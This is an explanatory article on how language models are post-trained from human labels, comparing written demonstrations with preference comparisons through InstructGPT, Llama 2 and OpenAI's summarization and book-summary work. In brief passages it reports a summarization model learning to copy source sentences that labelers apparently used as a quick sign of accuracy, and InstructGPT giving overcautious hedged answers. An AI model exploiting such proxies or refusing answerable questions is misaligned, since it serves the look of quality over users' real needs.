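# From written answers to preference comparisons: is rating easier, and are the labels good enough to train on?

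## What does a labeler do when writing an answer, and when comparing two?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows what one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, produced after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

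Developers call all of that further training post-training, and much of it has relied on labelers, people paid to write, compare or score text for the model to learn from. Their labels come in two main kinds. A demonstration is an answer that a labeler writes for the model to imitate. A comparison is a labeler's choice of the better of two model responses to the same prompt. Early recipes used both, and over time developers leaned more on comparisons, partly because judging seemed easier than writing. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, calls it "far easier" to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. "Easier" could mean that comparing is quicker, that labelers do it more consistently, or that they can judge answers they could not have written. Each claim needs its own evidence, and even if all three hold, the labels might still be too poor to train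 on.

### One prompt, two tasks

Suppose a patient asks, "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A good answer tells the patient not to combine the two without asking a doctor or pharmacist, explains why in plain words, suggests asking about paracetamol instead, and lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care.

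*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 labelers did both tasks for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. A labeler writing a demonstration works from the prompt alone. OpenAI asked labelers to infer what the user wanted, including things the user had not spelled out, such as a truthful answer, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. To answer the warfarin question, a labeler has to know the interaction or look it up, decide how much a worried patient needs to hear, and write the answer in the right tone. Most demonstrations were short, with a median of 39 tokens on prompts from OpenAI's customers and 18 on prompts that labelers had made up. A full answer about warfarin would probably have been among the longer ones.

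For a comparison, the labeler sees the same prompt with finished responses below it. For example, response A might tell the patient not to combine the drugs because of the risk of bleeding, and mention paracetamol, all in three flat sentences. Response B might be longer and warmer, explain how each drug works, and say an occasional dose with food is fine. In the InstructGPT interface, the labeler scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. The ranking is the part that matters for training. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which sped up collection.

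The written instructions settle much of that order. For its final evaluations, the project told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweigh helpfulness. Labelers could still prefer a much more helpful response that was slightly less truthful or harmless, but only outside "high stakes" domains, which included medical advice. So they should prefer A. For the training data, however, the project told the same labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. Someone who did not know about the interaction and went by warmth and detail could easily have picked B.

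Interfaces vary between projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post, because this revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would miss. They then marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so labelers could not mark a tie. Most developers train only on which answer the labeler preferred, not on how strong the preference was. Lambert notes that the Llama 2 team used the strength of the preference to set a margin in its loss, and that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

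### Training on a written answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. Older papers call it behavioral cloning. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the labeler's answer. The quantity that training makes as small as possible, the loss, is then

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the labeler's next token, given the prompt and everything the labeler wrote up to that point. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) has this formula, averaged over the dataset. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum runs over the answer only. In *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023), as in common practice, a mask removes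 the prompt's tokens from the loss, so that the model learns to produce replies to patients and not more patients' questions.

At every position, the loss rewards only a high probability on the exact token the labeler wrote. If the labeler wrote that ibuprofen "raises" the risk of bleeding, the loss penalizes any probability the model puts on "increases" as much as the same probability on "lowers". Stiennon and colleagues criticize the objective for not distinguishing between making up a fact and choosing another synonym. They add that it pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including bad ones.

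InstructGPT offers some evidence that a model's answers can improve even when it isn't getting better at matching the labeler's wording. The supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, meaning that their loss on demonstrations held out of training stopped improving. Ouyang and colleagues still trained them for 16 passes, because more training kept raising labelers' ratings of the answers.

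### Training on a choice

A labeler's choice between two answers gives the model no text to copy, so developers first use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts labelers' choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token.

The step from choices to scores comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, as Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that accompanies his book, recounts. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeler prefers A is

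$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the blunt warfarin answer 1.2 and the friendly one 0.4. Then $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$ and $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, and the predicted preference for A is 3.32 / 4.81, or about 0.69. The loss for one comparison is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

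If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores the other way, more than twice as hard. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler did not choose, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 0.69, so a score of 1.2 means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues fixed theirs by shifting all scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. The labels are relative too. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the one it was compared with. If both responses had approved the ibuprofen, the labeler would still have marked one as better.

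Labelers also differ over the same pair. The agreement rate is how often two labelers choose the same response from the same pair, and two people choosing at random would reach 50%. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. Agreement can vary widely from pair to pair within such an average. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair from the summarization data that split its voters 11 to 11 and another on which the vote was unanimous. The Bradley-Terry model can represent the first as a gap of zero and the second as a very large gap. On the warfarin pair, with its gap of 0.8, two labelers who choose independently would agree only about 57% of the time. An overall rate of 72.6% would result if every pair had a gap of about 1.6, but also if 45% of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, so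 the rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices from four fifths of their labelers and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted this second group's choices 69.6% of the time, a little less often than the labelers agreed with one another.

### How the scores steer the model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response in place of a labeler, and an optimization algorithm (PPO in InstructGPT) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 customer prompts for this stage, with no human labels.

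The score comes with a deduction. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from. A response that has become a hundred times likelier than it was at the start loses $\beta \times 4.6$ points. With their $\beta$ of 0.05 that is 0.23, a bit over a quarter of the gap between the two warfarin answers. The penalty preserves some variety in the output. It also keeps the model close to the kind of response on which the reward model learned its scores, since further out those scores are extrapolation.

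If labelers chose A in many comparisons like the warfarin one, the model would therefore become more cautious about drug questions in general, including questions about drugs that no labeler saw. If they kept choosing B, the model would become more reassuring across drug questions in the same way.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses the same chosen and rejected responses but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It defines a response's score as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Developers put this score into the ranking loss above and train the language model directly on the pairs.

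### What each label records

A labeler who writes a demonstration supplies the whole answer, so they can include the signs of internal bleeding even if the model would rarely have mentioned them. The demonstration doesn't mark which sentences mattered or include an example of a bad answer.

A comparison carries at most one bit, the answer to a single either/or question, and usually concerns responses the model has already produced, though Stiennon and colleagues also put human-written summaries into some of their pairs. If neither A nor B lists the signs of bleeding, ranking them can't supply the list. RLHF may still lead the model to include the signs, but only if the model happens to produce a response that lists them and the reward model scores it well. A label often carries less than a bit. When 95 labelers in 100 would choose the same way, one more choice carries about 0.29 bits. Ranking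 many responses gives more information, though less than the number of pairs suggests. Nine responses make 36 pairs, but a strict order of nine contains only about 18.5 bits, because A over B and B over C already imply A over C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate data, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit within a single pass, and they had to process all the pairs from a prompt as one unit.

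A comparison includes a rejected response, so it gives some information about what to avoid. Robotics researchers, who also train on both kinds of label, have tended to treat them as complements. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) found that learning from comparisons alone is very inefficient, because it tries to work out a complicated function from yes/no answers. It used demonstrations first to get a rough idea of the goal. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) has a theorem that demonstrations first and comparisons second is the most efficient order. These results are for robots, not chatbots, but InstructGPT's labels came in the same order.

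A demonstration can train any model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions, but Lambert says comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so developers have to keep collecting new comparisons as the model changes. A comparison is also a single bit that doesn't record the labeler's reason, so a labeler who chose A because B's advice was dangerous produces the same label as one who chose A because it was shorter.

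## Why did developers move from written answers to comparisons?

Developers came to collect far more comparisons than written answers, even though each comparison records much less information. Their reasons varied by project, and the earliest reasons had nothing to do with text.

### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that were hard to write as a formula. One existing approach was to have the program copy a person doing the task, but this fails when no person can do it. For example, nobody can demonstrate a backflip for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, though most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. The researchers therefore wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but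 can't perform it.

Labelers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. They picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the program trained on the predicted rewards while labelers compared new clips. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Each robotics task used 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, with no demonstrations. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, though the researchers made those comparisons themselves.

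Cost also mattered, because a program like this needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to score all of it would be too expensive. With a reward model doing the scoring, labelers judged less than 1% of what the program did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Most of that saving comes from the reward model, which can also learn from numerical scores, so it isn't an argument for comparisons in particular.

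They reported that comparisons were easier to give, and easier to give consistently, than absolute scores. They claimed that comparing was easier than demonstrating only where demonstrating was impossible. They based the claim about consistency on their experience with the tasks and gave no figures for it. Their controlled test used a simulated labeler that always knew the true reward, so it could only show which kind of label the program learned more from. Comparisons were clearly better on the robotics tasks, and neither kind was consistently better on the Atari games.

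Recognizing good behavior wasn't always easy either. In the game Qbert, the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge.

### Evaluation as an explicit assumption

A year later, DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a plan for training agents (programs that act on their own) to do what their users intend. The user's feedback would train a reward model, which would train the agent. The plan assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. It also assumes, as the backflip had suggested, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

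They used "easier" to mean that evaluating could take less labor, less effort or fewer insights. They also drew an analogy with computer science, which has formal measures of how hard a problem is. Some problems, such as sudoku, have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

Leike and colleagues named an exception to this assumption. When a question has only two possible answers, checking an answer takes as much knowledge as giving one. If the warfarin patient had wanted only a yes or a no, a labeler who could tell that "no" was right could have answered the question. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption holds again when the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. But that helps only if the labeler notices when an explanation is false. Response B in the warfarin example included an explanation that was wrong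 about the risk.

Leike and colleagues also argued against demonstrations because of the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, which is the difficulty of working out which of many past actions led to a result. In a game of Go, for example, it is hard to tell which moves won. People who demonstrate a task have to solve this problem in advance, because they need to know roughly the best way to act. Evaluators only have to judge the outcome, and the agent works out which actions mattered. Leike and colleagues concluded that an agent that follows people's demonstrations typically won't become much better than those people. Much of the appeal of evaluation in 2018 was therefore that it might one day produce agents that outperform their teachers.

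*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* is a research plan and didn't test the assumption. Leike and colleagues called the assumption an intuition and warned that the plan might not succeed. They expected some tasks to be too complex for people to evaluate unaided, and proposed that agents trained earlier should help the user judge later ones on those tasks.

### Comparisons reach language models

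OpenAI researchers then tried comparisons on text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers read a prompt and picked the best of four responses instead of writing their own. They made 5,000 comparisons for each style task and 60,000 for summarization.

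The researchers were interested in language tasks that had too few examples to imitate, or none, and where a formula for quality was a poor stand-in for the real goal. They showed labelers four responses at a time to get more use out of each reading of the prompt. As in the robotics work, they chose comparisons as an easier alternative to scoring, because people in early experiments struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores.

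Fine-tuning for style worked well with few labels. People preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time, and 20,000 comparisons did no better than 5,000. Summarization went less well. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source and skip the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. If so, the models may have learned to copy partly because it made summaries quicker to judge.

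Labelers in OpenAI's earlier project had approved summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. In the company's next summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the labeling by sending out comparisons in large batches, giving labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answering their questions in a shared chat room. They collected 64,832 comparisons.

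The project also used text written by people for supervised fine-tuning, but the writers were Reddit users rather than labelers. The dataset had 123,169 posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote the post, and the team held out about 5% of them. Stiennon and colleagues went beyond imitation mainly because its training objective doesn't measure quality as people judge it, which was what they cared about. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons by about 5 points, to about 65%.

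This is good evidence that a model can write better than the text it first imitated, but weaker evidence that comparisons beat demonstrations, because Reddit users who summarize their own posts aren't trying to write exemplary summaries. Paid writers with detailed instructions might have written better ones.

### InstructGPT paid for both

Ouyang and colleagues paid labelers to write prompts and answers because customers rarely sent the original GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. The team trained the first InstructGPT models on this writing. OpenAI then offered those models to customers in its online testing interface and collected the prompts those customers typed.

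The final training set for supervised fine-tuning had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, and labelers had written 89% of the prompts. There were fewer separate writing tasks than prompts, because the team turned some instructions into several training examples by attaching different sets of sample questions and answers. The training set for the reward model had 33,207 prompts, 80% of them from customers. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The rankings therefore covered customers' tasks much more than the demonstrations did.

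Training on rankings helped a lot. About 73% of the time, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. But this doesn't show whether ranking is a better use of a labeler's time than writing, because the InstructGPT model was trained on both kinds of label, and the other model didn't get an equal amount of extra writing in place of the rankings.

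Ouyang and colleagues presented their method as an extension of the summarization work to a much wider range of tasks. In their list of open questions, they said comparisons were not necessarily the most efficient signal, and suggested that labelers could edit responses or write critiques of them instead. The people who ranked InstructGPT's responses had also shown that they could write good ones. Ouyang and colleagues selected them using soft cutoffs of about 6 out of 7 for their average score on answers to sensitive prompts, and about 75% for agreement with the researchers' judgments.

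### Llama 2 stops writing and keeps comparing

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of a team moving its effort from written answers to comparisons. The team, at Meta, began with publicly available instruction data but found much of the third-party material too uniform and too low in quality for a chat model. They set aside millions of those examples, collected a smaller number of better ones from paid labelers, and saw clear improvement. They also found that different labeling companies and platforms could lead to markedly different models.

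Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 because tens of thousands had proved enough for a high-quality result. To check the quality of the data, the team also closely compared the labelers' answers with samples from the model trained on them, using 180 examples. The model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones, which surprised the team and suggested that they could put more of the labeling effort into comparisons.

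Touvron and colleagues say they stopped collecting written answers because they had enough, and they give the check of 180 examples as a reason for moving effort to comparisons. People often merge the two and say the check ended the writing. The check covered less than 1% of the demonstrations, and they write "often" without giving a figure. Still, it suggests that more written answers of the same quality would have taught the model little.

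Meta went on to collect 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 for every demonstration. Labelers still wrote the prompts, but then chose between two responses from different versions of the model, with different settings for randomness. They also marked whether the choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The average example was a conversation of 3.9 turns, with responses of about 234 tokens, much longer than most of InstructGPT's demonstrations. Having people write every answer would have required a lot more text. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and the team collected new ones using the latest version of the model before each round of training.

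Touvron and colleagues showed two responses at a time mainly to increase prompt diversity. Ranking nine responses produces many pairs about the same question, whereas a labeler who chooses between two can then move on to a different question. Ziegler and colleagues had instead shown four responses to get more data from each prompt. The better choice depends on whether a project is short of prompts or short of reading time, and neither decision depends on whether judging is easier than writing.

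The team mentioned ease later, when they looked back on the project. Many of them had initially preferred demonstrations because each one carries a denser signal and because reinforcement learning was known for being unstable. But reinforcement learning worked very well, especially considering its cost and speed, and the team gave three explanations for this.

- Labelers write very differently from one another, even when they are good at it. A model that imitates them all learns the bad answers along with the good ones. People are "arguably" less at odds with each other when they compare two answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give the bad ones low scores.
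- A model that imitates people can't write better than the most skilled of them.
- People can give useful feedback on writing that is better than their own. Few people are accomplished artists, but most can appreciate and criticize art.

The claim remains arguable because the team didn't test it by giving the same labelers both tasks. To illustrate it, they showed that the worst answers gradually disappeared in successive versions of the model. This shows the effect of the whole training process, and it would look much the same if labelers varied as much when comparing answers as when writing them, as long as the reward model averaged out their differences.

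The claim about a ceiling applies to copying what people have written. Llama 2's training avoided that ceiling by having the model imitate its own best answers, as judged by a reward model trained on labelers' preferences. In this step, called rejection sampling, the model wrote many answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the highest-scoring one.

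The analogy with art may be the weakest of the three. An art critic can rely on how a painting looks, but a labeler judging the warfarin answers needs a fact that isn't on the page, and response B reads better.

### Three different claims

| Project | Written answers for imitation | Human choices | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | None | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | People can recognize behavior they can't demonstrate |
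| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | None from labelers | 5,000 per style task, 60,000 for summaries, each the best of four | Examples to imitate are missing or insufficient |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Posters' own summaries of up to 123,169 Reddit posts | 64,832 pairs | Imitation optimizes the wrong thing |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 12,725 prompts | 33,207 prompts, four to nine responses ranked for each | Extends the summarization method to general instructions |
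| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 pairs | Cost and speed, less variation, no ceiling set by the writers |

The word "easier" has covered several different claims in this history, and evidence for one of them often gets used to support another.

Labelers might produce more comparisons per hour than written answers. Christiano and colleagues timed their labelers, but on video clips and without demonstrations for comparison. Touvron and colleagues mention speed and cost without giving figures. A fair test would time the same people on both tasks with the same material, as OpenAI did in a later project on summarizing books.

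Comparing might be more consistent, meaning that two labelers, or one labeler on two days, would more often give the same label. The 2017 and 2019 projects claimed that comparing is more consistent than scoring. Only Touvron and colleagues claim that it is more consistent than writing, and it is hard to say what a fair test of that would look like. Two labelers can write excellent answers about warfarin that don't share a sentence, so variation in writing isn't necessarily error. Comparisons look more uniform partly because labelers have only two answers to choose between.

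Finally, people might be able to judge answers they couldn't have written. The backflip example, Leike and colleagues' argument about credit assignment, and the analogy with art all support this claim. It matters most for the future, because a model that knows more than its labelers will routinely produce such answers, but it has the least direct evidence in these papers. People could see everything they needed to judge the backflip, whereas a medical answer or a mathematical proof may look right and still be wrong.

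Labelers can work quickly and agree with each other but still give bad labels. Suppose ten labelers each take twenty seconds over the warfarin pair and all choose the friendlier answer, B. Their labels would teach the model to give dangerous advice. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes checking a reference before choosing A is slower but gives a much better label.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with ease

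Some arguments for training on judgments would hold even if judging were as much work as writing. Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, was puzzled about why reinforcement learning should beat learning from demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), he settled on an argument about honesty that, in his view, made reinforcement learning necessary for models like ChatGPT.

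The argument is that training on many written answers teaches a model to state things whether or not it has learned them, because the labeler can't see what it has learned. Suppose the labeler writes a correct answer about a rare drug interaction. If the model learned about that interaction in pretraining, the answer trains it to report what it learned. If it didn't, the answer trains it to make a confident, specific claim that nothing it has learned supports. Writing "I don't know" instead doesn't solve the problem, because it trains the model to withhold answers it has learned.

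Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs, so training can depend on what the model knows without anyone having to inspect its internals. A hypothetical scoring rule might give 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know". A model that knows a topic and gets 95% of its answers right averages 0.9 points by answering. A model that is guessing and gets 25% right averages −0.5, so it scores higher by saying "I don't know". Under this rule, answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

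This works only if the person or program doing the scoring can tell right from wrong. Ordinary comparisons don't guarantee that, because a labeler shown two invented answers still picks one as better. John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, also saw reinforcement learning as important for reducing invented facts. The Decoder, a news site that covered his views, described two weaknesses in OpenAI's method at the time. The reward model predicted which of two answers was better, but gave no useful signal of how much better or how correct it was. Labelers also didn't always have the information to check a statement.

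The evidence from InstructGPT is mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, its models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained on neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so we can't tell from these figures which of them helped. Comparisons seem to have taught the model to be too cautious. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what can be known.

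Training on judgments also seems to carry over better to new tasks. Stiennon and colleagues trained models only on Reddit posts and then had them summarize news articles. The best one nearly matched a model trained on news summaries when the two wrote summaries of similar length. Lambert claims more broadly that RLHF generalizes far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning. He suggests this is because RLHF trains on whole responses rather than one token at a time.

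### Demonstrations stayed, and people lost some of the judging

The 2017 work used comparisons without any demonstrations, while InstructGPT and Llama 2 both began with written answers and then added comparisons. This record doesn't fit the simple story that developers tried demonstrations, found comparisons easier and switched. Meta also kept using written answers to teach particular things. To give Llama 2 a sense of time, it collected 1,000 demonstrations about dates, including answers to questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president.

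Models could also supply both written answers and comparisons. Touvron and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticized and revised its own answers, and the revisions replaced data labeled by people. A model also replaced people in ranking the outputs. Touvron and colleagues wrote that supervised data might no longer be the gold standard.

In early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, RLHF drew much of the interest in post-training. By September 2026, when Lambert updated his textbook, it had become one part of a longer process. He now describes three methods, each with a different purpose.

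Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format and basic instruction following. RLHF can't replace this step because it needs a good model to start from. But labelers don't have to write the answers. Models can generate text for training, called synthetic data, and Lambert devotes a chapter to it.

Comparisons matter in preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF and related methods such as direct preference optimization. Lambert says it works mainly on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and improves ability less. He also warns that it costs far more than supervised fine-tuning and can have side effects, such as a bias toward long answers. Still, he finds that it is needed despite attempts to get by on a limited amount of supervised fine-tuning. Developers now also use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, and have to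 decide how to balance it with human labels.

The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a piece of code with tests, and gets a reward if its answer passes a program's check. Lambert traces the method through Tülu 3, which added it to the training of a general assistant, and DeepSeek R1, which used it on a larger scale to train a model to reason. It fits Leike and colleagues' assumption well, since checking the result takes almost no effort, and it provides the reliable score that Goldberg's argument depends on. People still have to supply problems with known answers or write the tests, but they don't have to write full solutions for the model to copy.

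Many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no such check. Developers cover part of the gap with rubrics, lists of criteria that another model can use to check a response. With a rubric, a model could confirm that an answer about warfarin mentions the risk of bleeding and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist. It would be harder to write a rubric for whether a worried patient would read the answer to the end and trust it, so developers still ask people to compare answers for that.

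## How much time does comparing save?

The simplest way to test whether comparing is easier than writing is to time labelers who do both. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did this at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, and the same trained labelers wrote some summaries and compared others.

Reading a whole novel for every label would take far too long, so the team split the work. A program cut each book into passages, and a model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The model then summarized those summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Labelers worked on one step at a time. After reading the input, they either wrote a summary or chose the better of two written by the model. Both tasks used the same guidelines on coverage, accuracy and coherence.

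### Minutes per label

Wu and colleagues estimated that, for passages taken directly from a book, labelers needed 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading time, a demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4, so comparing saved 38% of the time.

Most of the time saved came from using one reading of a passage for several comparisons. Labelers typically made three per passage, which cut reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison and total time to 2.3 minutes. That made comparing 2.8 times as fast as writing. The measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes, or 3.6 times as fast as writing. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the three comparisons usually covered all the pairs among three summaries, so labelers read three summaries instead of six. The third choice overlaps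 with the first two, so the three comparisons together give at most 2.58 bits of information instead of 3.

Writers could in principle also read a passage once and write several summaries of it. The team tried this briefly but gave up because the summaries were too similar.

If reading takes $R$ minutes, writing $W$ and comparing $C$, and labelers make $k$ comparisons per reading, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{R + W}{R/k + C}$$

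The estimate of $C$ is a bit uncertain. Wu and colleagues also say that comparing was "about twice as fast" as writing, excluding reading time, but 1.5 minutes for comparing against 4 for writing is 2.7 times as fast. If comparing took 2 minutes instead, the speed-up with three comparisons per reading would be 2.3. Their statement that comparing was about 40% faster with reading included fits 1.5 minutes if "faster" means less time per label, and 2 minutes if it means more labels per hour.

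The formula also shows that comparing saves little time when reading takes much longer than writing. Wu and colleagues had labelers read some books in full, which took over 12 hours each on average, plus over an hour to write the summary. With one comparison per book, even an instant choice would save only about 8% of the time. Splitting the book made comparisons worthwhile by keeping the reading short. At the later steps, where labelers read the model's summaries of earlier text, writing a summary took 10 to 15 minutes, as did making three comparisons.

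Splitting the book made some errors harder to catch, though, because labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been working from. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model summarized this as a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A labeler who checked only the passage could easily have approved the summary.

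Looking up facts counts the same as reading in this formula, because a careful labeler has to do it whether writing or comparing. Suppose checking whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin takes 5 minutes, writing the answer takes 4, and comparing two answers takes 1.5. The writer needs 9 minutes and the careful comparer 6.5, a saving of 28%. A comparer who skips the check finishes in 1.5 minutes, six times as fast as the writer, and in a timing log this would look like a gain in efficiency.

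### A hundred hours of labeling

The choice between writing and comparing also affects how many different passages the labels cover. Here is what 100 hours of work would produce at the speeds Wu and colleagues reported.

| Task | Minutes per label | Labels | Passages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a summary | 6.5 | about 920 | about 920 |
| One comparison per passage | 4 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Three comparisons per passage, estimated | 2.3 | about 2,600 | about 860 |
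| Three comparisons per passage, measured | 1.8 | about 3,300 | about 1,100 |

Sharing readings gives the most labels, while one comparison per passage gives the most variety, which is what Meta wanted for Llama 2.

Counting labels overstates the advantage of comparisons, because each one contains so little information. Wu and colleagues put a comparison at less than one bit and a demonstration at potentially thousands. By their count, the roughly 2,600 comparisons in the table hold at most about 2,200 bits, so 100 hours of comparing could record no more information than one written summary. The comparisons can still be useful, since most of the bits in a summary record choices of wording that hardly matter. But we can't tell which task is the better use of time from the number of labels per hour. We also need to know how good the resulting models are.

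### What the time bought

The summaries in OpenAI's Reddit project were often poor, so training a model to imitate them was not a fair test of imitation. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the two methods using demonstrations from their own trained labelers. They used a model with 6 billion parameters and only the passages from the start of each book, to save labeling time.

They trained three models by imitation alone, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then trained the first two further with reinforcement learning, using about 5,000 comparisons for the first and about 10,000 for the second.

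- The model with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as the one with 10,000 demonstrations.
- The model with 10,000 of each did significantly better than the one with 20,000 demonstrations.

Per label, comparisons were no better than demonstrations at first but much better later. Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons are more efficient once the model has passed a certain level of quality. One likely reason is that a choice between two bad summaries teaches the model little. Each extra demonstration also helped less as more were added. Meta's decision two years later to stop at 27,540 demonstrations fits this pattern.

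At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 2.3 per comparison, 10,000 demonstrations take about 1,080 hours, while 5,000 of each take about 730. The mixture produced a similar model in about a third less time, so comparisons were already worth collecting at 10,000 labels. With 20,000 labels, the mixture took about 1,470 hours instead of 2,170 and produced a better model.

This is the most direct evidence that comparing saves time in a way that matters for training, but it comes from one small model, one kind of task and one round of reinforcement learning. The team didn't try other mixtures, such as 15,000 demonstrations with 5,000 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show when to switch from writing to comparing.

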